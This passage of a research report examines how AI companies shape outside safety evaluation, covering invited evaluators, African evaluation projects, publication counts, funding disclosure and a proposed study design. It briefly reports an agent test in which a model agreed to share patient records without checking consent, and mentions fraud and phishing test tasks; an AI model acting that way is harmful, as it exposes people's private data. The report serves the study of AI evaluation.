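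Anthropic has discussed pilots in which nonprofits would use their own funding. This would remove the most obvious conflict, although the nonprofits would then need donors who will pay for long and expensive work. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites the collapse of the energy company Enron as a warning about auditors who earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. It recommends that evaluators disclose their financial relationships, that companies use standard terms so they can't shop around for a lenient evaluator, and that people wait before moving between a company and its evaluator. A waiting period would deal with the kind of job talks that Bak-Coleman found in METR's November assessment of Anthropic.

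### Risks the companies already name

Most invited work concerns dangers that the companies' safety policies already cover. In June 2026, The Decoder reported that Amodei wanted mandatory outside testing in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The projects announced by December closely match this list. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a wider scope, including emotional dependence on chatbots and the encouragement of self-harm, which company policies cover only in part. It still leaves out slower changes, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI.

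Even Anthropic's deepest level of access would do little for a psychologist studying emotional dependence, because it excludes customer data.

The companies have mostly selected evaluators who already shared their concerns. METR, Apollo and SecureBio were interested in dangerous capabilities, deceptive models or biological weapons before they were invited. METR's agreement with OpenAI, however, offers a rare written record of how a plan changed after a company gave its input. In October, METR proposed a broad survey of misalignment. In November, OpenAI agreed to an assessment of a single training run and acknowledged in a footnote that this was "less expansive" than the proposal. Within that run, METR will set its own priorities and decide which searches and experiments to try.

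## African evaluation projects and control of the framework

METR could negotiate with OpenAI over the scope of an assessment because it is well known and has tests of its own. Newcomers rarely have that bargaining power. A company can recruit them widely, as OpenAI did when it sought a broad geographical spread for its red-teaming network, and still decide every question they work on. Sumaya Nur Adan and six colleagues studied this problem in African projects that evaluate AI, and published their findings in November 2026 as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*

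### Rules, content and infrastructure

Adan and colleagues look at four aspects of an evaluation: power, access, adequacy and independence. Access means the terms on which evaluators can use models and computers, including how long they have access and who can withdraw it. An adequate evaluation is technically sound and suits the place it is meant to describe. Evaluators are independent if they can choose what to test, publish the results and carry on without anyone's approval.

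Power in an evaluation project consists of design authority, which is control over what a team tests and how, and infrastructure authority, which is control over the computing power, data, funding and model access that the work needs. Design authority divides into framework authority over the evaluation's rules and content authority over the tasks, data or translations that people supply within those rules.

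Suppose a researcher in Nairobi writes a task that tells an AI agent to impersonate a bank in a text message. Writing the task gives her content authority. The agent writes half the message and then asks which bank to name. Whoever decides whether this counts as a failure has framework authority, and whoever can rerun the task on a different model has infrastructure authority.

Two of the study's coding rules strongly affect its results. The study treats a foundation grant as the evaluator's own resource, because the evaluator controls it for the funded period, but treats free credits from a company as only partial control, because the company can withdraw them.

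### Twelve African projects

Adan and colleagues searched for African evaluation projects from November 2022 to December 2025. They found more than 200 possible sources, examined 47 closely and kept 12 projects, eight of them led from Africa. Three researchers independently coded every project from public documents, then discussed their disagreements until they agreed. The projects fell into three groups, and a fourth arrangement, running tests that others designed, appeared only among the government institutes the study also examined.

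| Arrangement | Who designs the evaluation | Who controls the infrastructure | African projects | Independence of African participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | Outsiders, sometimes with African input | Outsiders | 4 | None in one, minimal in one, not assessed in two |
| Dependent innovation | African researchers | Outsiders, or the project used none | 5 | Partial in three; the other two ran no models |
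| Constrained independence | African researchers | African researchers, fully or partly | 3 | High in two, partial in one |
| Execution without design | Outsiders | The evaluator | 0 | Not applicable |

The main result is that design authority without infrastructure authority never gave African researchers more than partial independence.

The two highly independent projects were fairly cheap. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, studied speech recognition with a grant from the Hewlett Foundation and used about 20 hours of processor time. South African universities built SAfriSenti, a collection of tweets in five languages for testing whether software can recognise positive and negative opinions. They used their own computers, some paid cloud services and volunteer annotators. Both teams worked with models they could train or adapt, and neither depended on access to a company's closed chatbot.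 Researchers who want that much independence may therefore have to choose a topic they can study with models they run themselves.

A shortage of hardware doesn't explain every case. In a project led from Barcelona, hospitals in five African countries supplied fetal ultrasound scans, and Spanish researchers designed and ran the tests, which needed only one consumer-grade graphics card. Ten people from African institutions are listed as authors, credited with collecting images. The African sites had no role in the design and analysis, and donated computing power would not have given them one.

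### Kenya's part in the joint tests

Two of the 12 projects are joint tests run by an international network of government AI safety institutes. Adan and colleagues also recorded what each of the network's ten members did in all three of its published tests, to find out whether the pattern came from African poverty or from the way countries share this work. Singapore and the United Kingdom led parts of every test and ran models in each. Kenya and Canada have no documented role in running models in any test. Canada is rich, so national income alone cannot explain the division of labour.

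In the second test, in early 2025, the institutes asked two models to respond to risky prompts in ten languages. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, report that Singapore ran the tests in every language and wrote the guide for annotators, the people who judged the replies. Kenya's institute annotated and analysed the Swahili replies. Of the 699 prompts in the full set, 651 came from benchmarks by Meta and MLCommons, an industry consortium, and 48 came from a Japanese dataset. Kenyan annotators could decide whether each reply was acceptable, but they had not chosen the prompts or the kinds of harm to test.

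Kenya did more in the third test, which took place in July 2025 and covered AI agents. Its staff wrote ten tasks about fraud, including phishing and impersonation, and the simulated tools an agent would need to carry them out. These were only ten of the roughly 156 tasks in each language, but every language used the same set, so they also appeared in the French and Japanese versions. Kenya again translated, annotated and analysed the Swahili material, while Singapore ran the tests on its own platform.

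*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) includes the Kenyan team's finding that the agents behaved acceptably in 35 per cent of the Swahili tasks, compared with about 40 per cent in English. The better of the two models agreed to share patient records for "research purposes" without checking who wanted them or whether the patients had consented. The team concluded that models need to fit regional expectations about privacy more closely.

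The automated scoring worked badly in Swahili. Two other models used as judges disagreed with the Kenyan annotators on about 38 and 42 per cent of the tasks. The developer of one judge lists English as the model's only supported language. These errors did not affect the agents' scores, because the institutes used the human verdicts, but they would matter a lot if someone later dropped the human annotators to save money.

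With models to run, Kenya's institute could have tested changes to the judges, as France's did. Under the original instructions, each judge had to work out what kind of task it was looking at, although the organisers already knew. France's institute wrote new instructions without that step, added a question about whether the agent's tools had failed, and tried them in a complete run on a model it hosted itself. The Kenyan team recommended adjusting the judges for languages like Swahili, but there is no record that it tried to test such a change. Of the four institutes that contributed substantially to the third test's design without leading it, only Kenya's has no record of running models.

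The documents can't show whether Kenya wanted to run models and couldn't, or agreed to specialise. It may also have had more opportunity to run them than the coding suggests, because Vij and colleagues put the datasets for the second test in a public repository and both models had open weights. With enough computing power, Kenya could probably have repeated that test whether or not the network gave it a formal right to do so.

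### An African-led benchmark with OpenAI's money

Uhura's researchers began with more control over its design. *Uhura* (Bayes, Azime and colleagues, 2024) describes how members of Masakhane, a grassroots community of researchers on African languages, and their partners translated two English benchmarks into Amharic, Hausa, Northern Sotho, Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu. One contains school science questions, and the other, TruthfulQA, tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions about subjects such as health and law.

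The team recruited professional translators and paid them above the local living wage. A coordinator for each language checked the work, and translators could skip or flag questions that made no sense in their language. GPT-4o, the OpenAI model tested in the red-teaming campaign, answered 80 per cent of the truthfulness questions correctly in English but averaged 58 per cent in the African languages. The model is now out of date, but the result was unfavourable to OpenAI, which wanted people to use its chatbot worldwide.

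OpenAI paid for work on the datasets and supplied API credits, and three of the 14 authors worked there. Bayes and colleagues also thank OpenAI staff for discussions that "helped shape our research direction". This is unusually direct evidence that a company influenced a research agenda, although it doesn't show what the team would have done otherwise. Adan and colleagues code the design as African-led, which seems broadly fair, but the acknowledgement suggests that OpenAI had some influence on the design as well as control of the infrastructure.

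OpenAI probably didn't create the team's interest in African languages. Four of Uhura's authors had already worked on *IrokoBench* (2024), a set of translated tests in 17 African languages. Its main supporter was the Lacuna Fund, a charitable fund for datasets. OpenAI selected people already doing similar work. It may also have steered them towards testing truthfulness, which is closer to its safety concerns than school mathematics, but only the researchers could confirm that.

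Company credits may also affect whose products researchers test. For *IrokoBench*, OpenAI's credits paid for tests of GPT models and Google's credits supported tests of Gemini. *AfroBench* (2023), a collection covering 64 African languages that has grown since its first release, received credits from both companies. The two closed models in its main comparison came from those companies, and the researchers wrote that cost had limited their choice of models. They might have picked these popular models anyway. Uhura included a Claude model despite OpenAI's funding, so credits from one company don't always stop researchers from testing a competitor's models.

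The South African company Lelapa AI instead used credits to train and test its own small language model. Microsoft gave it free use of eight powerful processors for this work. Lelapa AI kept ownership of the model but still relied on Microsoft for computing.

### How the coding produces the result

The study's main result follows largely from its definitions. Adan and colleagues define partial independence as controlling design and publication while depending on infrastructure that someone else can withdraw. A project that controls its design but not its infrastructure fits that definition, so it could not have scored "high". Adan and colleagues acknowledge that the link is partly built into their definitions, but they still present the result as something learned from the cases.

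Under the rule on credits, a project gets a lower rating if a company can withdraw its credits, even if the company never does. The study gives no example of a provider cutting off one of these teams. The hope of future access could still make researchers more lenient, as with invited evaluators, but the documents can't show whether it did. Interviews would be a better way to find out.

The coding also appears inconsistent. The study counts Lelapa's credits as partial control, as the rule requires, but treats the infrastructure for Uhura, IrokoBench and AfroBench as wholly external. Applying the rule to these three benchmarks would move them from dependent innovation to constrained independence. Constrained independence would then have six projects instead of three, and dependent innovation would have two instead of five. Neither of the two remaining projects ran any models. There may be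 a good reason for the difference, since Lelapa ran its own model on borrowed computers, while the benchmark teams also needed the companies' models. A clearer rule would separate control of computing from control of the model.

Twelve projects are also too few to represent a continent, especially when the sample leaves out poorly documented ones. The joint tests are even weaker evidence about company programmes, because governments ran them. Seven of the 29 records on the institutes are blank because the report on the first test named only its three leaders. The study is much more useful for asking who controls an evaluation than for estimating how often newcomers lack that control.

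### The case for established frameworks

Newcomers can gain a lot from using other people's frameworks, most clearly the ability to compare results. If researchers wrote separate questions in English and Swahili, a lower Swahili score might mean only that the Swahili questions were harder. *IrokoBench* acknowledges that original questions in each language would have been more natural, but it uses translation to compare the same sentences across all of them.

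A comparison like this can support a local demand for better safety. In the 2025 test of agents, Korean annotators compared 239 results from tasks that existed in both languages. In 50 cases an agent passed in English and failed in Korean, while the reverse happened in nine. Some of the gap may come from stricter Korean annotators, but it gave South Korea's institute a concrete reason to ask for more safety training in Korean, and a test with only Korean questions could not have revealed the gap.

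Shared rules also help with quality. Annotators in the same test disagreed about whether an agent could safely send someone's personal details to a doctor without removing the name. If countries settle such cases differently, their results can't be compared. Seah and colleagues recommend agreeing on difficult cases before testing starts.

New researchers can also learn faster when someone gives them a working guide and a spreadsheet that calculates the results. Kenya's institute moved from annotating replies to writing tasks within about five months. It may have been able to write tasks from the start, but working on the earlier test probably made the later one easier.

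Shared formats let researchers build on one another's work, whereas a test with its own format and scoring might never be used again, even if it suits one town perfectly. *AfroBench* includes all three datasets from *IrokoBench* and works with a free testing program that many laboratories already use. It also has a smaller version for people who can't afford the full one.

### What newcomers lose when they must use them

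These are good reasons to offer newcomers an established framework, but weaker reasons to require one. A framework designed elsewhere can miss harms that matter locally, and its users may never notice because it doesn't score them. TruthfulQA concentrates on misconceptions familiar in the United States and Europe. A model could repeat a dangerous Hausa-language rumour about a local remedy and still get a perfect score because the test doesn't include that rumour. Of the three multilingual safety projects in the African study, only the test with Kenya's fraud tasks included risks that Africans had defined.

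The Kenyan company Qhala found the same weakness in HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers. Its team argued that HealthBench neglected tropical diseases and assumed Western clinical practice, and proposed an alternative based on official treatment guidelines. The team needed only public documents, which shows that newcomers can challenge a company's framework without the company's help. But the team didn't run the alternative, so other researchers can't yet compare the two.

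Translation can also hide differences in meaning. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), an AI judge agreed with a native speaker's verdicts 95 per cent of the time. But it treated "they're still learning" as similar to a Swahili phrase that means "it is just childishness", which the native speaker thought was harsher. If the remaining 5 per cent consists mainly of insults and social slights, the judge is missing what a local expert was there to notice, even though 95 per cent agreement would satisfy most researchers.

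Repeatedly translating and annotating also holds people back in their careers. They get better at those tasks, but can earn authorship without learning to design a study or defend its conclusions. The organisers then have an apparently sensible reason to give the next design job to someone else. Kenya's progress suggests that this isn't inevitable.

A shared core with local additions would keep most of the benefits of both approaches. Each institute could run the common tasks, then add a category of harm that it defines and scores itself. Results on the local tasks could be compared between countries only if every institute ran them, which would take a lot of extra work. If nine institutes each added ten tasks and translated all of one another's, every language would gain 90 tasks on top of the existing 156 or so. It would be better to keep most additions local at first and move the most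 revealing ones into the shared core later.

### Shared priorities, publication and lasting access

Adan and colleagues similarly recommend that each participant in a joint test lead at least one category of harm or family of tasks, including its scoring. This would change who controls the framework, which recruiting a more varied group cannot do by itself. It would also take time that small teams may not have. Four Kenyans helped write the report on agents, compared with about 12 people from Singapore, so Kenya might need money for staff before it could lead part of a test.

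Consultation is a weaker form of influence, because organisers can listen and change nothing. In Research ICT Africa's *Learning from the Just AI Conference* (2026), a discussion of global AI governance, African scholars call for participation from agenda-setting onwards and for transparent records of how people's contributions affect decisions. Company programmes could easily adopt this. For example, a company could publish the topics its outside researchers proposed, say which ones it accepted and explain why it rejected the rest.

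Publication rights are also easy to grant, at least for public models. Participants need permission to publish separately, disagree with the joint conclusions and reuse the tasks they helped to write. Adan and colleagues found no published rules on publication in the commercial access programmes they examined, though under its general API policy OpenAI welcomes papers and does not ask to approve them. These rights do little for people who never got to pursue their own research question, because they protect those who already have results.

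Lasting access is harder to provide. None of the 12 projects had all three of dedicated computing, a permanent team and a mandate lasting several years. Kenya's institute came closest, but has no documented computing of its own. Credits that last longer would help researchers repeat a test each time a company updates its model. But researchers will still have the same reason to be cautious if the company can cancel the credits at will.

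Governments and foundations could solve much of this for open models by paying for computers and staff, and the South African and Barcelona projects suggest that some useful work needs little hardware. With closed models, no grant can force a company to keep an account open. Newcomers who want to test those models need a contract that limits the company's reasons for withdrawing access and lets someone outside the company hear appeals, much as the safe harbour proposal recommended in 2024.

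## What publication counts and interviews show

The African study covers 12 projects, too few to show what a whole field is working on, while publication counts cover thousands of papers. If outside researchers were following the companies' priorities, universities should publish safety papers that increasingly resemble the companies' papers, and should neglect the same subjects.

### Five companies and six universities

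Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, which produces material such as text and images. The papers date from January 2020 to March 2025. Each had an author at one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). A keyword search and an AI model picked out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 795 from the universities and 383 from the companies. The model then put each paper into one of eight categories:

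- testing and evaluation
- alignment
- interpretability and transparency
- privacy and security
- safety of AI agents
- ethics and bias
- policy and governance
- risks after release, such as addictive or manipulative products

Many papers have authors at several institutions, so the study divides the credit. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets half a paper. On this measure, safety and reliability made up 16 per cent of the companies' generative AI papers and 12 per cent of the universities'.

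The companies concentrated on alignment and testing and became less interested in bias. Universities kept working on bias, which suggests that they do not simply follow the companies.

Strauss and colleagues also searched all the generative AI papers for eight subjects that matter once a system is in use. Only 6 per cent of university papers and 4 per cent of company papers dealt with any of them. The table gives their counts, adjusted for authorship, and the rates calculated from them.

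| Subject | University papers | Company papers | Per 1,000 university papers | Per 1,000 company papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 15 | 5 |
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 15 | 6 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 10 | 6 |
| Accuracy, including invented facts | 28 | 24 | 8 | 16 |
| Behaviour, including persuasion and flattery | 16 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
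| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Universities wrote about misinformation at nearly three times the companies' rate. Companies wrote about accuracy at twice the universities' rate, perhaps because customers notice wrong answers. Both groups wrote very little about how chatbots affect people's behaviour, and none of the papers covered addiction or relationships with chatbots.

Universities may share that last gap because they lack data. The companies hold the records of people's conversations, and outsiders can't easily study the habits of a million users without them. If so, the companies influence what universities study by withholding data rather than by publishing lists of topics. The search terms are also imperfect. "Reward-hacking", where a model finds a way to score well without doing what its developers wanted, counts as a behavioural subject even though it often concerns training. A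 paper on pupils who rely on chatbots might contain none of the search terms.

Chesterman and Loy treat the companies' focus on pre-release work as evidence that companies influence the focus of safety research. Companies certainly affect the field's overall mix of topics by publishing so much. But we can't tell from a count of their papers whether they changed any university researcher's plans.

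This appears to be the latest count of its kind, and it stops just as Anthropic's first fellowships were beginning. An earlier count, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. Improving human feedback accounted for 39 per cent of them and interpretability for 24 per cent. Only one paper concerned model organisms, and none concerned AI control. Delaney and colleagues didn't expect companies to gain much more reason to study model organisms, and suggested that the subject might progress slowly without outside support. Anthropic now lists both model organisms and AI control among its priorities for fellows. Because company agendas can change this quickly, anyone testing whether outsiders follow the companies would need to know when each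 priority appeared.

### Citations and company money

The companies in the 2025 count published fewer than half as many papers as the universities but received more citations (119,845 against 78,858). These citations are evidence of influence, though not necessarily over which topics researchers choose. A researcher might cite a company paper to criticise it, or because it describes the model used in an experiment. A few papers can also dominate the totals. Strauss and colleagues note that their data seem to omit OpenAI's main paper on training models to follow instructions, which has about 13,000 citations. OpenAI's total without it is 17,709.

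Readers also can't tell who funded a paper from where its authors work. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues, 2025) looked for funders in the acknowledgements of 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences, published between 1998 and 2022. Of these, 4,801 acknowledged company funding, 25,190 acknowledged only other funders and 19,820 named none. The median number of citations was 86 for company-funded papers, 44 for papers with only other funders and 10 for papers that named none.

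The study also reports that 12 per cent of company-funded papers had a high citation impact, against 4 per cent of those with other funders and 2 per cent of those with none. These figures are less reliable because they match each group's h5-index divided by its number of papers. Company-funded papers have an index of 570, which means that 570 of them have at least 570 citations each. Dividing the index by the number of papers favours small groups. Suppose two groups are equally well cited, with one paper in 20 having at least 20 citations, one in 100 having at least 100, and so on. A group of 400 papers would have an index of 20, or 5 per cent of its papers, while a group of 10,000 would have an index of 100, or 1 per cent.

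Gnewuch and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations, and say that funding accounts for 13.3 per cent of the variation. Researchers usually calculate this share by squaring the correlation, which here gives less than 2 per cent.

One study measured insularity by comparing the share of company-funded papers' citations that go to other company-funded papers with the average share across papers of all funding types. The difference was 2 percentage points, as it would be if the shares were 12 and 10 per cent. However, the equivalent difference was larger for papers with other funders and for papers with no declared funder. Researchers in all three groups may simply cite people who work on similar problems.

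Company-funded papers cited a slightly narrower range of fields. The ten fields they cited most received 77 per cent of their citations, compared with 75 per cent for papers with other funders and 72 per cent for papers with no funder. But the data cover AI in general and end in 2022, before OpenAI's red-teaming network, its Fast Grants and both companies' fellowships began.

### Ties that papers leave out

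Acknowledgements in papers appear to miss many company ties. In their 2025 review of industry influence, Bak-Coleman and colleagues counted over a thousand people to whom Meta had publicly awarded funding or fellowships, but found only 472 papers by independent academics that acknowledged Meta's support. One person can publish several papers or none, so these numbers don't give a rate of non-disclosure.

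Several of the same researchers then checked individual authors. For *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) searched 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals for authors who had worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, collaborated with their staff or received their money within the three to five years that the journals' disclosure rules cover. They found such a tie for 49 per cent of the papers, but only 20 per cent mentioned one anywhere. For the journals' academic editors, public sources recorded only 14 per cent of the years of company funding listed on their CVs. If AI researchers disclose as little, many of the "unfunded" papers in the study by Gnewuch and colleagues had company support.

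Of the authors, 21 per cent had a tie, far below the share of papers, because a paper counts as tied if even one author has a tie. The top 10 per cent of authors received 79 per cent of all company support, measured in years of funding or collaboration.

This study provides the best evidence that company ties are associated with research topics. Among its five subject groups, papers on why people share misinformation had more ties than expected, while papers on how platforms work had fewer. A social media company might well prefer research on users' mistakes to research on its own design. The 2025 review calls this kind of preference "industrial distraction" and compares it with Coca-Cola's funding of research on obesity and lack of exercise. Yet Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they cannot tell whether companies changed scientists' priorities or supported scientists who already shared the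 companies' priorities.

The comparison with AI is also imperfect because AI companies' safety research examines their own products. If this research diverts attention, it is more likely to divert it from current harms to those that future models might cause.

University affiliations can hide company ties too. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that an article on AI policy did not disclose the company affiliations of five of its 17 authors. The article now carries a note that several authors have unlisted affiliations. A count based on listed institutions would treat all five as independent academics.

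### What researchers say about industry

Interviews can reveal motives that don't appear in publication records. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. They studied why the field does so little research with human participants, so industry influence was only a secondary topic.

Five interviewees, including the only one who worked at a company, raised concerns about industry. A manager at a nonprofit said that companies have business reasons to make their models seem extremely robust, and that people trust their evidence because they assume the companies have the best scientists. A doctoral student thought that AI safety researchers were probably prejudiced against traditional academic work. If they are right, companies may influence the field partly through prestige. But these comments are about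 whose research people trust, and don't describe a company programme changing someone's research topic.

The interviews contain more direct evidence about supervisors and costs. One student's supervisor mainly wanted better benchmark scores, so the student planned to fit other interests into a doctorate that still looked like ordinary AI research. After losing a major grant, another researcher couldn't run a $300,000 study of how people interact with AI. A third said a purely computational paper costs under $1,000. Credit awards are usually $1,000, which would cover an entire paper of that kind but only a three-hundredth of the human study. Credits make computational research even cheaper, though companies didn't create the original difference in cost.

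Bo and colleagues argue that funders also discourage research on people by describing their grants in technical terms, and give OpenAI's Fast Grants and UK AISI's Alignment Project as examples. This is plausible, but the interviewees did not report it. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through one conference, and acknowledge that their volunteers probably already favoured research with human participants.

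### Why topics might match anyway

Suppose a company adds AI control to its fellowship list and university papers on the subject double the next year. The company might have caused the increase, but it and the university researchers might also have reacted to the same alarming incident. Someone might have released a free tool that made the experiments easier, or a philanthropist might have started paying for them. The company might also have got the idea from a university.

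Strauss and colleagues suggest that companies and universities share an intellectual source. They trace much alignment and evaluation work to philosophical writing about existential risk, and argue that this outlook spread through the companies and eventually into academia, through centres at Berkeley and Stanford. They mean this as a criticism, but it is also a possible reason, other than the influence of company programmes, for university researchers to work on the same problems as companies. People who already share a view of the danger will often choose similar problems, whoever pays them.

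Hiring can also produce misleading trends. If a Stanford student who studies jailbreaks joins Anthropic and keeps studying them, the company's output on jailbreaks rises and Stanford's falls, although nobody has changed topic. Strauss and colleagues found surprisingly few papers written jointly by academics and company researchers, but they note that academics constantly move to company laboratories and back.

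Funding, employment and co-authorship also create different pressures. An employee may need permission to publish, while someone with API credits from OpenAI does not. A co-author at a company may have shaped the whole project or merely supplied some data. If a study counts these ties together, readers can't tell which of them matters.

Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, studied targeted grants from the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, and found that it took a substantial amount of money to move a scientist even slightly away from their usual topics. Computer science students can probably switch more easily than biologists, who may have laboratories full of specialised equipment. Still, his result is another reason to look for companies steering newcomers rather than established professors.

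### Applicants just above and below the line

The best way to isolate a programme's effect would be to compare applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed out. OpenAI's grant records would allow this. The Research on Research Institute's *Largest study of its kind* describes such a comparison for research grants. Researchers would also need to look at both groups' earlier work, in case the application scores favoured the company's topics.

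Suppose a fellowship admits everyone who scores at least 80 out of 100, and researchers compare applicants who scored 80 or 81 with those who scored 78 or 79. Before applying, 30 per cent of each group worked mainly on the company's listed topics. Two years after the fellowship, the share is 60 per cent among those admitted and 45 per cent among those rejected. It has risen by 30 percentage points in the admitted group and 15 in the rejected group, so the fellowship's own effect is about 15 points. Researchers who followed only the fellows would have estimated the effect at 30 points.

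The researchers would need to exclude papers from the fellowship, because the company's mentors choose those topics. They should also decide what counts as a listed topic before seeing who got in. A computer could score how closely each person's papers match the wording of the company's list. Economists have applied this method to a Swedish foundation's calls for research on particular subjects.

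They would also have to check for manipulation near the cut-off. If reviewers raise a favourite's score from 79 to 81, past a cut-off of 80, the groups on either side are no longer alike. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (2019) used this design to study applicants near a funding threshold, and tested whether suspiciously many scores fell just on one side of it. In that study, people who narrowly missed funding later published more highly cited papers than people who narrowly won it. But the Research on Research Institute reports little robust evidence of this effect across different funders, and suggests that selective reapplication may explain it. A study of fellowships should therefore follow all applicants, including those who leave research. If it tracked only people who kept publishing, it could miss a fellowship's main effect, which might be to keep people in the field.

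Rejected applicants are also an imperfect comparison, because applying can change people. *The important thing is not to win, it is to take part* finds, using data on a Swiss grant, that scientists benefited from competing whether or not they won. If rejected fellowship applicants also keep working on their proposals, comparing them with fellows would measure the effect of winning a place but miss some of the programme's wider influence. To measure that influence, researchers could also follow similar people who never applied. Social Science Space's *simply applying for a competitive grant is a win* (2018) describes this approach for SINERGIA, a Swiss programme for interdisciplinary teams. This approach brings back some of the selection problem, since people who apply may already have been planning to change direction.

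Sample size is another difficulty. Researchers would need about 170 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the 15-point difference in the example. OpenAI made only 50 Fast Grants, so a study of that programme could detect only a very large effect. A study of fellowships would probably have to combine several cohorts or programmes. The credit schemes have far more applicants, but their effect on each person is probably smaller and so harder to detect.

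Companies would need to release each applicant's score, the cut-off, the decision, the date and the plans stated on the form. They would also need to release the list of topics at that time and enough identifying information to find the applicant's earlier and later work. Companies could ask for consent on the application form, and a university team could keep the records confidential and publish only group results. If a programme matches people to mentors without scoring them on a common scale, it could instead draw lots among applicants whom the reviewers consider equally good, which would make the accepted and rejected groups comparable.

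No one appears to have published a study of this kind on an AI company's programme.
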